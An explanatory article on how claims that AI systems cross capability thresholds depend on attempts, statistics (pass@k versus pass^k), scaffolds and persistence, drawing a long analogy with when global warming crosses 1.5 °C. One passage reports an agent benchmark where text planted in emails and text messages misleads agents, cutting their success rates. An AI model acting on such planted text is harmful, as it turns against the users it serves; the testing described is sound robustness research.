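# One-off and sustained threshold crossings in claims about AI capability

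## What it can mean to say that an AI crossed a threshold

A capability threshold is a level on some measure of what an AI system can do, such as the pass mark of an exam or the average score of human experts. When people say that a system has crossed one, they usually mean that it scored above that level on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking each one. The same score can reflect one success after many failures or success every time anyone tests the system.

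An invented example shows how much the possible meanings differ. A tester gives a system ten tasks, repeats the whole set five times, and wants to know whether the system is above 65%. Each try at one task is an *attempt*, and each pass through all ten is a *run*, so the table holds fifty attempts in five runs.

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
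| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 5 |
| 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 5 |
| 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 5 |
| 4 | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 4 |
| 5 | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | 3 |
| 6 | – | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | 2 |
| 7 | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | 2 |
| 8 | – | – | – | ✓ | – | 1 |
| 9 | – | ✓ | – | – | – | 1 |
| 10 | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Score | 50% | 50% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 28 of 50 |

Three headlines would accurately describe these results: the system solved 90% of the tasks at least once, it scored 70% in one run, and it solved 30% of the tasks every time. The first two figures are above 65%, and the third is far below it. None of the headlines includes the success rate over all fifty attempts, which was 56%.

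Reporting the average success rate would help, but very different patterns can produce the same average. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) construct three grids, each showing four attempts at each of ten tasks, with an overall success rate of 60%. In one grid, the system solves six tasks every time and the other four never. In another, it solves nine tasks at least once but none every time. In the remaining grid, it solves three tasks every time and eight at least once.

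Real systems show the same spread. Lia and Dipta ran the open-weight model Qwen3.5 122B four times on 618 tasks involving everyday apps. Its success rate was 33%, but it solved 65% of the tasks at least once and only about 8% on all four attempts. For OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 92%, 96% and about 87%. The three figures converge as a system approaches a perfect score, so the choice among them matters most while the system is still improving on the test.

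### The parts of a threshold claim

A claim that someone else could check has six parts: the system, the tasks, the number of attempts, the statistic taken from them, the cut-off value, and the period over which the result must hold. For the invented data, a complete claim would be that this model, in this software, has an average success rate above 50% on these ten tasks, with one attempt per task, over five runs in one week. Headlines tend to include only the model's name and the cut-off, so readers fill in the rest from their own assumptions.

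Whether an AI crosses a threshold can depend on the software around the model as well as the model itself. A language model only produces text. A *scaffold*, which many papers call a harness, is software that gives the model tools, feeds the results back and manages its steps. A model working through a scaffold is an agent. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that a test of an agent measures the model and scaffold together. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). If the threshold were 50%, the model would have crossed it in Claude Code but not in the standardised scaffold. The paper adds that people read such a number in three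 incompatible ways: as a fact about the model, as a sign of the field's progress, and as a guide to a product they might deploy.

How much the scaffold matters is disputed. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared swapping the scaffold with rerunning the same one, and on one set of hard tasks each changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Some reported scaffold effects may therefore be ordinary, unmeasured variation between runs. The scaffold's effect also seems to depend on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models and found a reliability of 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, with a wide margin of error. It sensibly advises that a claim about a model needs tests in several scaffolds, while a claim about a product can treat the scaffold as part of what is being tested. Hardware can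 also affect scores. In internal experiments at Anthropic, the best-resourced and worst-resourced setups scored 6 percentage points apart on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0.

A benchmark's name does not fully specify the tasks either. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, reports that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. Organisations also use different prompts and settings for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and settings for one model, the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. On a test this short, that spread is statistically indistinguishable from chance variation, yet some of the scores would pass a 77% threshold and others would miss it.

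The number of attempts and the choice of statistic cause larger misreadings. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) separates three questions that one score can seem to answer: how well a system does on one attempt, how well it does with retries, and whether it succeeds on every attempt. The usual measures are pass@1, the success rate on single attempts; pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts; and pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

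The choice of statistic can also change what counts as a success. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 106 long office tasks in real business software and graded each one at several checkpoints. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 43.9% of the checkpoint credit but fully completed only 3.8% of the tasks. On one expense claim, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 earned 16 of 20 points but failed the task, in part because it had dated a bill one day early. A model that completes about four tasks in a hundred can therefore be described as scoring "44% on office work", which a reader will probably take to mean that it completes 44.

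The cut-off is mostly the simplest part, provided that someone writes it down before the results arrive. Otherwise a tester can pick one that the score already clears. The wording also matters, because run 4 in the table meets a threshold of "at least 60%" but misses one of "above 60%". *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, Japan and the European Union, tells evaluators to define precisely and in advance what they are measuring, since that definition limits the claims the results can support.

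It is easy to forget that a claim about crossing a threshold applies to a particular period. Companies sometimes update the model behind a service, so a score from March may not describe the model customers use in June. Jarmak points out that testers cannot remove this drift by repeating the test, and recommends testing a pinned version of the model or recording that the provider does not offer one.

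### Three readings of a crossing

A *first exceedance* is the first measurement above the threshold. In the table, run 3 is the first exceedance of 65%. It proves that the system can score that high, but it is little evidence of how often it will. Climate scientists face a similar problem when a single year is more than 1.5 °C warmer than the pre-industrial average.

A *single-run estimate* uses the score from one run to estimate the system's success rate. A tester who stopped after run 1 would have reported 50%, and one who happened to see only run 3 would have reported 70%. Both reports would be honest, but the first would be too low and the second too high. Whether the 70% counts as a first exceedance or a single-run estimate depends on how the tester got it. If the tester kept running the benchmark until a score exceeded the threshold, the result is a first exceedance, and using it to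 estimate typical performance will overstate the system's performance.

A *sustained crossing* is performance that stays above the threshold over repeated measurements, according to a rule fixed in advance. If the rule requires all five runs to be above the threshold, the invented system has a sustained crossing of 45% but only a first exceedance of 65%. Two people who argue about whether it "really" crossed may have different levels in mind.

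The rule also has to specify which score must stay above the threshold, because an average that stays above it does not guarantee steady results on any particular task. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of how well agents organise scattered information, includes three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra with identical settings. The average scores differed by at most 0.4 points, but scores on individual tasks changed by an average of 5.9 points between runs.

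### Why identical attempts give different results

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates this with a customer service agent that has just received a refund request. In this hypothetical example, the agent has a 64% chance of looking up the order, 20% of escalating the case, 14% of asking a question and 2% of refusing. So about one attempt in three doesn't start with the most likely step. Each later step builds on the earlier ones, so a small early difference can lead to a different course of action and a different result.

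Testers can switch off the random draw and have the software always take the most likely token. This reduces the variation without always removing it. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the remaining variation to arithmetic. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers handle many users' requests in batches, and the batch affects the order of addition. When two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen, and the text continues from that token.

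Agents' results also vary because their surroundings change, as when a webpage is updated or a database takes too long to answer. Hydari and Iqbal stress that a tester who could hold all these conditions constant could reproduce a run exactly. People who use a commercial AI service over the internet cannot hold them constant, so each attempt is in effect one draw from a range of outcomes, and a single success leaves the success rate very uncertain.

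### Two senses of "sustained"

"Sustained" can mean that one fixed system keeps succeeding at the same tasks. It can also mean that success continues when the tasks vary, when a newer version replaces the system, and as time passes. Repeating a test many times in an afternoon provides evidence about the first sense but almost none about the second.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw a closely related distinction between consistency (the same behaviour under identical conditions) and robustness (performance that holds up under rewording, tool faults and changes in the environment). An agent that always handles a request to cancel a subscription but always fails when the customer asks to "end my plan" is consistent but not robust. They count both properties as parts of reliability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria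 and benchmarks, instead contrasts reliability with robustness, and groups performance over time with performance over repetitions. A claim that a system is "reliable" may therefore include robustness or leave it out, depending on which sense the speaker intends.

A model can solve a task reliably on repeated attempts and still fail often when the task's surroundings change. Lia and Dipta kept each task's instruction and correct result the same but added hazards to the surroundings, such as an email in which an acquaintance asks for a different password from the one the user chose. Without the hazards, GPT-5.6 Sol solved about 87% of the tasks on all four attempts. With them, it solved only 44% on at least one of four attempts. Claude Fable 5.1, which ran once in each setting, fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. More repetitions without the hazards would not have revealed these drops.

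The size of the drop depends on the hazards, which Lia and Dipta designed themselves. The agent lost 3.6% of its earlier successes when text planted to mislead it came in an email, and 24.3% when it came in a text message. A claim that success persists should therefore specify which changes it covers.

Testing whether a capability persists across versions requires a different test. Anthropic describes how developers keep a once-difficult set of tasks after an agent has learned to pass nearly all of them, and rerun it to catch any decline. The tasks are then used to check that the agent still does the work reliably, rather than whether it can do it at all.

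### Who needs which reading

For a forecaster, the two readings can give different dates. A sustained crossing can never come before the first exceedance of the same threshold, so a prediction about one will look wrong if someone scores it against the other. The readings also matter to buyers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards institute, lists procurement among the decisions that evaluation reports inform. A company that can easily check several answers and keep the best may need only one success among them, while a company whose agent deals directly with customers needs success every time, including on days when a tool fails. Regulators may need both readings, because a single success may be reason enough to act on a dangerous capability, and a single failure may cause harm if a system is allowed to work unsupervised.

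## One year above 1.5 °C and twenty years above it

Climate scientists have argued over a threshold of this kind for years. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly 200 governments agreed to keep global warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. The UN's World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2025) has pointed out that the Agreement does not define how long the temperature must stay above 1.5 °C before the world has missed the goal.

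The omission matters because global temperature fluctuates from year to year as it rises. El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years, can push the global average well above its trend for months. To even out such swings, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, averages temperatures over 20 years and dates a crossing to the middle of that period. For example, the average for 2001 to 2020 reached 1 °C, so the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather dates that crossing to 2011 in *The first month above 2C* (2026).

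This is now the usual reading of the Paris goal, but it is a convention. The closest thing to an official ruling is a 2022 UN decision that countries assess the goal "over a period of decades", without specifying how many. Bevacqua, Schleussner and Zscheischler (2025) quote that decision in *A year above 1.5 °C signals that Earth is most probably within…*, a study of what a single hot year implies.

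### Months and years above the line

The first month above 1.5 °C was January 2016. In two temperature records, every month from July 2023 to June 2024 was at least 1.5 °C above the pre-industrial average. Other records did not show all twelve months at or above that level, according to *Reaching the Paris Agreement’s 1.5°C limit* (2025), a commentary from the climate policy institute Climate Analytics.

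Calendar 2024 was then the first full year above 1.5 °C. WMO averaged six datasets and got 1.55 °C, plus or minus 0.13 °C, so it called the exceedance "likely". Four of the six datasets were above 1.5 °C. Most of the margin comes from estimating earlier warming rather than from measuring temperatures in 2024. WMO compares each year with the 1981–2010 average, then adds 0.69 °C for the warming since 1850–1900, a figure that is itself uncertain by 0.12 °C. Scientists therefore know how much 2024 differed from 2023 with more certainty than they know whether 2024 was above 1.5 °C.

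Headlines omitted these qualifications. Australian Geographic's *2024 global temperatures surpassed 1.5°C Paris Agreement threshold, confirms WMO* explains only in its text that one such year does not mean the Agreement has failed. A month later, Insurance Journal published *It's 'Virtually Certain' the World Has Already Breached 1.5C Warming Limit* (2025). Bevacqua and colleagues had used "virtually certain" for the narrower claim that the first year at 1.5 °C falls within the 20-year period whose average reaches that level. Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported at the time that the researchers on this study and a companion paper stressed that they had not shown a breach.

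The next year, 2025, was cooler, at about 1.43 °C according to WMO's *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026), so anyone who had treated 2024 as the crossing would have had to say that the world had crossed back. Yet 2023 to 2025 was the first three-year period to average 1.5 °C, according to the European weather centre ECMWF (Insurance Journal, 2026). Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the EU's climate service, Copernicus, called it virtually certain that 2026 would be the second calendar year above 1.5 °C, and expected the average for 2023 to 2026 to exceed 1.5 °C as well.

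The same argument has since started about 2 °C. November 2026, during a very strong El Niño, was 2.05 °C above the pre-industrial average, the first month on record above 2 °C. *World crosses 2C warming threshold in November* (2026), an AFP report published in The Korea Herald, explains in its third paragraph that the Paris goals refer to decades. Even the monthly record is provisional. It comes from the one dataset that reports this quickly, and Hausfather notes that datasets have recently differed by as much as 0.1 °C, twice the margin by which November passed 2 °C.

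For the long-term average, POST's *Understanding the 1.5°C global warming level* (2026), a briefing for the UK Parliament, expects 1.5 °C in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The date of "the" crossing therefore varies by a decade or more with the measure:

| What has to reach 1.5 °C | First time |
|---|---|
| One month | January 2016 |
| Each of twelve months in a row | July 2023 to June 2024, in two records |
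| One calendar year | 2024 |
| The average of three years | 2023 to 2025 |
| The average of 20 years, dated to its midpoint | Late 2020s or early 2030s (projected) |

### The ten-year wait

A 20-year average centred on a given year needs about ten years of data from after that year, so with observations alone, scientists can confirm a crossing only about a decade late. According to *Approaching 1.5°C* (Betts, Belcher and colleagues, 2023), the world passed 0.5 °C in 1985 and 1.0 °C in 2011, but scientists could not have confirmed these crossings from 20-year averages until 1995 and 2021.

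Average warming over the last 20 years understates the current level, because the midpoint of that period is a decade old and the world has kept warming since. At the end of 2022, the 20-year average was 1.03 °C, while methods designed to estimate the current level gave about 1.24 °C.

Betts and colleagues, most of them at the UK's Met Office, propose averaging the past ten years of observations with projections for the next ten to get a 20-year average centred on the present. For 2022 the result was 1.26 °C, with a range of 1.13 to 1.43 °C, according to the University of Exeter, where Betts also works. One objection is that half of the data are forecasts. The assumed emissions made little difference, since three scenarios gave 1.23, 1.24 and 1.25 °C, but a different forecasting method gave 1.31 °C.

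If the ten projected years turned out to be 0.1 °C too warm on average, the 20-year figure would be 0.05 °C too high. At the recent rate of human-caused warming, 0.27 °C a decade, the crossing would be announced about two years too early. An error of that size seems acceptable if it avoids a ten-year wait. Betts and colleagues compared their measure with several others on the 1.0 °C crossing, and all the dates fell between 2011 and 2016. The POST briefing also reports that the measure performs well on past crossings, although Betts is one of the briefing's two authors.

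WMO has been trying to settle on one method for measuring long-term warming. In mid-2024 it convened about ten experts, who first estimated that warming at about 1.3 °C. Schonhardt (2025) reported in *Is the 1.5-degree limit toast?* that by March 2025 their range was 1.34 to 1.41 °C and there was still no official measure. At the current rate, the world takes about two and a half years to warm by 0.07 °C, the width of that range.

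### What a first warm year predicts

In February 2025, *Nature Climate Change* published two papers on whether a short exceedance could be an early sign of a sustained one. Bevacqua and colleagues began with warming levels the world had already passed: 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 °C. For each level, they found the first single year above it and the first 20-year period whose average reached it. In every case, that first year fell within the 20-year period.

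They then looked for the same pattern at 1.5 °C in climate simulations, keeping only the models whose past warming matched observations. In the scenario closest to current policies, the first year above 1.5 °C fell inside the 20-year period in all 26 models. The figure was about 99% across the scenarios without stringent emission cuts and around 75% across those with them.

This finding is narrower than it sounds. A 20-year average cannot reach 1.5 °C unless at least one of its years does, so the first such year cannot come after the period ends. The pattern can fail only if that year comes before the period begins. Being inside the period also doesn't mean that the crossing has happened, because the IPCC dates the crossing to the middle of the period. If the 20-year period began in 2024, the crossing would come in 2034.

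The five past levels are also weaker evidence than five independent cases would be, because they all come from one planet and largely from the same decades. The argument depends more on the simulations and on an experiment with artificial data. For that experiment, Bevacqua and colleagues generated 20,000 temperature series for each combination of a warming trend and a yearly scatter around it. The first warm year usually fell inside the 20-year period when the trend was steep and the scatter small, but often came earlier when the trend was gentle and the scatter large. The recent trend of 0.026 °C a year is steep compared with the observed scatter of 0.084 °C. The probability for 1.5 °C would fall to 50% only if warming after the first hot year slowed to about 0.005 °C a year, a fifth of the recent rate.

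In the other paper, Alex Cannon of Environment and Climate Change Canada started from the twelve consecutive months above 1.5 °C and drew a stronger conclusion. According to Climate Analytics, Cannon found a 60 to 80% probability that the long-term average had already reached 1.5 °C, even allowing for El Niño. Eos gives 76% for the scenario closest to current policies, but describes it as the chance that the twelve months fall within the 20-year period, which is a weaker claim. The stronger claim fits what Cannon told the magazine, that in most models long-term warming passes the threshold before twelve such months occur.

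Climate Analytics objects that Cannon used only the two warmest temperature records, and that the twelve-month run did not happen in some of the others. It also objects that both papers rely on models that use projected emissions and other influences after about 2015. These models leave out events such as the 2022 Tonga eruption and the cut in sulphur pollution from ships, either of which may have affected the hot months. If something outside the models helped to cause the heat, the heat is weaker evidence about the long-term average. Bevacqua and colleagues accept this caveat but think their result still holds, because the first warm year in the simulations falls well inside the period.

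Later estimates count against Cannon's stronger conclusion. In December 2026, more than two years after the twelve months ended, Hausfather put long-term warming at only 1.4 to 1.5 °C. Projections support the weaker conclusion. Hausfather expects the 20-year average to reach 1.5 °C between 2026 and 2029 if recent trends continue, and more than 70 scientists, in a report summarised by Nation Thailand, expect it to do so around 2030. If the crossing comes on any of those dates, 2024 will fall within the 20-year period.

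### A noisy series with a trend

A small calculation shows why the first year above 1.5 °C comes before the underlying temperature gets there. It assumes that the underlying temperature rises by 0.02 °C a year and that each year's reading differs from it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. The table counts down to the year when the underlying temperature reaches 1.5 °C.

| Years before the crossing | Underlying level | Chance that this year is above 1.5 °C | Chance that there has been at least one such year by now |
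|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.30 °C | 2% | 5% |
| 8 | 1.34 °C | 5% | 14% |
| 6 | 1.38 °C | 12% | 30% |
| 4 | 1.42 °C | 21% | 53% |
| 2 | 1.46 °C | 34% | 78% |
| 0 | 1.50 °C | 50% | 94% |

Before the underlying temperature reaches 1.5 °C, no single year is more likely than not to exceed that level. But each year is another chance to do so, and the first exceedance typically comes four years before the underlying temperature crosses, when it is about 1.42 °C. A year that exceeds 1.5 °C at that point will be at about 1.56 °C on average, so using it as an estimate of the underlying temperature would give a figure 0.14 °C too high.

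The four-year lead depends on the trend and scatter chosen. With the trend and scatter that Bevacqua and colleagues took from observations, it shrinks to about two years. With a trend of 0.005 °C a year and the original scatter, it grows to almost thirty years, and the first warm year usually falls outside the 20-year period. Real years are also not independent, since one El Niño can warm two in a row, so the example is only a rough guide to the actual climate.

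Monthly temperatures vary more than annual ones, so the first month above a threshold tends to come even earlier than the first year. Hausfather estimates that the first month above 1 °C came 21 years before the 20-year average reached that level, and that the gap for 1.5 °C should be only 10 to 12 years. Hausfather attributes the shorter gap mainly to faster warming, because the average then takes less time to rise to the level of a spike of a given size.

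### Definitions that require persistence

Some other definitions in climate science require a threshold crossing to last. The US National Weather Service declares El Niño based on the temperature of a stretch of the central Pacific, measured since February 2026 relative to the rest of the tropics. *Implementing a Relative Oceanic Niño Index* (Timofeyeva, 2026) sets out two rules. For current conditions, the index must average at least 0.5 °C over three consecutive months. For the historical list of El Niño events, it must stay above 0.5 °C for at least five overlapping three-month seasons in a row, which takes seven months. Forecasters can therefore respond to an early sign of El Niño without recording it as an event.

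The longer rule is a little less strict than it looks, because neighbouring seasons share two of their three months, so one extreme month raises the average of three seasons. The classification of past events can also change, because the rule depends on the index. When NOAA (2026), the weather service's parent agency, changed the index, it reclassified past events even though it kept the 0.5 °C threshold and the five-season requirement.

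Researchers who predict an ice-free Arctic do not share a rule for when it has been reached, so their predictions refer to different events. "Ice-free" usually means less than 1 million square kilometres of sea ice, because thick ice north of Greenland outlasts the rest by more than a decade. *Projections of an ice-free Arctic Ocean* (Jahn, Holland and Kay, 2024) sorts the predictions into two groups. Some give the earliest ice-free month, which one unusual summer could produce. Others predict when conditions will be "consistently" ice-free, which researchers have defined as five ice-free years in a row, a running average over five or more years, or a probability above 66%.

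The earliest ice-free September could come in the 2020s or 2030s, and consistently ice-free Septembers could begin between 2035 and 2067. The gap is only a few years if emissions are very high, but about 15 years if they are low. As in the temperature example, a stronger trend leaves less time between the first occurrence and the lasting change. A persistence rule still leaves some ambiguity, because there are two common ways to measure how much ice there is. Switching from one to the other moves the ice-free date by eight years on average in the models that Jahn and colleagues examined.

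### From temperatures to AI scores

As in the climate case, if successive AI systems are improving and their scores vary, the first score above a threshold will tend to come before typical performance reaches it. How early it comes depends on how fast the systems improve compared with how much their scores vary, so the climate result doesn't give a fixed lead time for AI. Separate evidence is needed to show whether early AI successes are followed by reliable ones. The two-stage El Niño rule is easier to apply, since reports on AI could also give a first date and a confirmed date.

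Climate records differ from AI tests mainly because the climate is a single noisy series with a trend, and nobody can rerun 2024 to find out whether its heat was a fluke. An AI tester can run the same model a hundred times in a week, so confirming what the model can do need not take ten years. But the tester can also rerun a benchmark until one score clears the threshold.

AI scores also vary in more ways than temperature measurements do. Temperature datasets differ by perhaps 0.1 °C, but they all estimate the same quantity. Two scores for one AI model may come from different scaffolds, prompts or tasks, and so may not measure the same thing. A 20-year mean temperature describes a single climate, but averaging AI scores over time does not help much because the average of four successive models may not describe any of them.

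The oceans and atmosphere change slowly, and past emissions have already committed the world to some further warming. A developer, by contrast, can replace an AI model in a day, and even a year of scores above a threshold would not apply to its replacement.

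## Solved once or solved every time

An AI tester can rerun the same model as often as the budget allows, and so has to decide how to count the repetitions. Pass@k and pass^k count them in opposite ways, and for a single task both follow from the success rate. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the other attempts. An attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case there is at least one success, so:

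pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The probability that all k attempts succeed is p multiplied by itself k times:

pass^k = p^k

With one attempt, pass@k and pass^k both equal p. As k grows, pass@k rises towards 100% and pass^k falls towards zero, unless the system always succeeds or always fails.

| Success rate | pass@4 | pass^4 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.8% | 6.3% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
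| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% | over 99.99% | 43.0% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 96.1% | over 99.99% | 92.3% |

Raising a system's success rate per attempt from 50% to 90% hardly changes pass@8, which was already nearly perfect, but it raises pass^8 from 0.4% to 43%. The success rate needed to cross a threshold therefore depends on the measure. A system needs a success rate of only 25% to reach 90% on pass@8, but 98.7% to reach the same score on pass^8.

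### Estimating both from a few attempts

Testers don't know p, only that c of their n attempts succeeded. Chen, Tworek and colleagues showed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its early coding model Codex, that substituting c/n for p in the formula for pass@k gives a biased estimate. For a task with a 50% success rate, the true pass^4 is 6.3%, but a tester who makes four attempts and uses c/n will get 16.6% on average, because three successes out of four already count as 32%. The same substitution gives an average of 83% for pass@4, when the true figure is 94%, so it makes the two measures look closer together than they are.

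The unbiased method is to imagine drawing k of the n attempts at random and to work out how often the draw contains no failures, or no successes. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With five successes in six attempts, for example, there are 15 possible sets of four attempts, and five of those sets leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%. The estimate of pass@4 is 100%, because any four of these attempts include at least one success. For a whole benchmark, testers calculate the figure for each task and average the results. The ten invented tasks in the first section, with an average success rate of 56%, have a pass@2 of 71% and a pass^2 of 41%.

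An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. If n equals k, each task scores either 0 or 100%, and luck on a single attempt can decide which. Chen and colleagues sampled 200 attempts at each problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

They also found that the best settings depend on k. When a small version of the model chose its words more randomly, pass@1 fell but pass@100 rose, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. The best pass@1 and the best pass@100 that a developer reports may therefore come from different settings.

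### Why the average success rate is not enough

The formulas apply to one task at a time. Using them on a benchmark's average success rate gives wrong answers whenever some tasks are harder than others. Both systems in this table succeed on half of all attempts:

| Success rates on individual tasks | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 100% on a third, 50% on a third, 0% on a third | 50% | 67% | 33% |

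In the second system, the tasks it always solves count fully towards both measures, and the tasks it never solves count towards neither. It behaves like the first system only on the middle third of tasks. More attempts per task would barely change the second system's results, whereas the first system would fail at least once on nearly every task in eight attempts. For a given average success rate, pass@k is highest and pass^k is lowest when every task has the same success rate, so calculating them from the average either exaggerates the gap between them or leaves it unchanged.

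*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which introduced pass^k, tested AI agents on customer service for a shop and an airline, with a second language model playing the customer. The agent had a set of company rules and tools for changing orders or bookings. An attempt succeeded only if the final database matched the one correct outcome and the agent had given the customer the required information. Yao and colleagues argued that pass@k suits programming, where tests can identify a working solution, but that customer service needs consistency.

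GPT-4o, the best model at the time, succeeded on 61% of attempts at the shop tasks. Its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was a little under 25%. If its success rate had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have handled some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

The repeated attempts also differed slightly, because Yao and colleagues turned off random sampling for the agent but left it on for the simulated customer. Much of the variation therefore came from customers wording the same request differently, so their pass^8 measured robustness as well as consistency.

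The statistic has outlasted the original tasks. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists two successors of τ-bench among its legacy evaluations. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the tests to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by pass@1 to separate consistency from overall ability. For the two systems in the table above, that ratio would be 25% and 75%. The ratio means little without the success rate, because a system that solves the same 10% of tasks every time and never solves the others would get 100%.

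### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that today's leading models still show a gap between solving something once and solving it every time, even on questions that most people find easy. Google DeepMind released the benchmark in November. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, each made up of an original question and three variants that change details such as names, word order or layout but require the same skill. More than half of the prompts include an image. One prompt shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

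Eighteen models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered every prompt six times without tools, and another model marked the answers against a reference. Kelly and colleagues estimated pass^4 for each prompt from the six attempts, then multiplied the four results in a family together. The product is the probability that 16 attempts, four at each prompt, are all correct. One wrong answer in six on a single prompt is enough to cut the family's score from 100% to 33%. The "at least once" figure for a family is the probability that at least one of the 16 attempts is correct.

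| Model | Single attempts | One prompt, at least once in 4 | One prompt, all 4 | Family, at least once in 16 | Family, all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 100% | 80.5% |
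| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The top five models all reached 100% on "at least once" but only 80.5% to 92.4% on "every time". Across all 18 models, the gap between the two scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on whole families.

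GPT-6.2 Astra failed on 2.2% of attempts, and its chance of at least one failure in 16 attempts at a family was nearly 8%. Faisal (2026) misread the second figure in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, a news report on the benchmark, writing that even the best model "fails nearly 8% of the time".

The family gap also combines inconsistent answers to the same prompt with consistent failure on particular prompts, because a model gets full credit for "at least once" if it can answer just one of four different questions. On individual prompts, the top five models scored 97.0% to 98.4% for at least one success in four and 93.8% to 97.5% for four out of four. For GPT-6.2 Astra the difference was only 0.4 points, so almost all of its failures came from a few prompts that it got wrong nearly every time. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely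 fail these tasks for lack of underlying ability. That holds if answering one question in a family shows the ability to answer the other three. If each prompt counts as a separate task, the best model cannot do about 2% of them. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on whole families came from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and half from prompts it answered correctly only some of the time.

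Failures clustered on particular prompts. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one failed prompt. Different models often failed on the same prompt, and in one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. About 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mainly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. An AI model classified the errors, but a second one put nearly the same share under visual perception.

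Giving the models more time to reason helped much more with text than with images. For Gemini 4 Carbon, moving from low to high effort raised the "every time" score by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks and by 3.1 points on visual ones.

People made mistakes too. Four people tried each original question, and Kelly and colleagues kept only the families where at least three got it right. Even on those questions, people were correct only 90.8% of the time. Nobody measured how often a person would get all 16 attempts right, so the models' "every time" scores have no human equivalent.

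Kelly and colleagues also filtered the prompts by how difficult they were for AI. They kept an original question only if at least one of five older models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and they filtered the variants in a similar way with seven models. Because each original question got 20 attempts in total, the filter could keep questions that the models only occasionally got wrong as well as questions they couldn't answer. If all five models had a 97% success rate on a question, it would still have a 46% chance of being kept.

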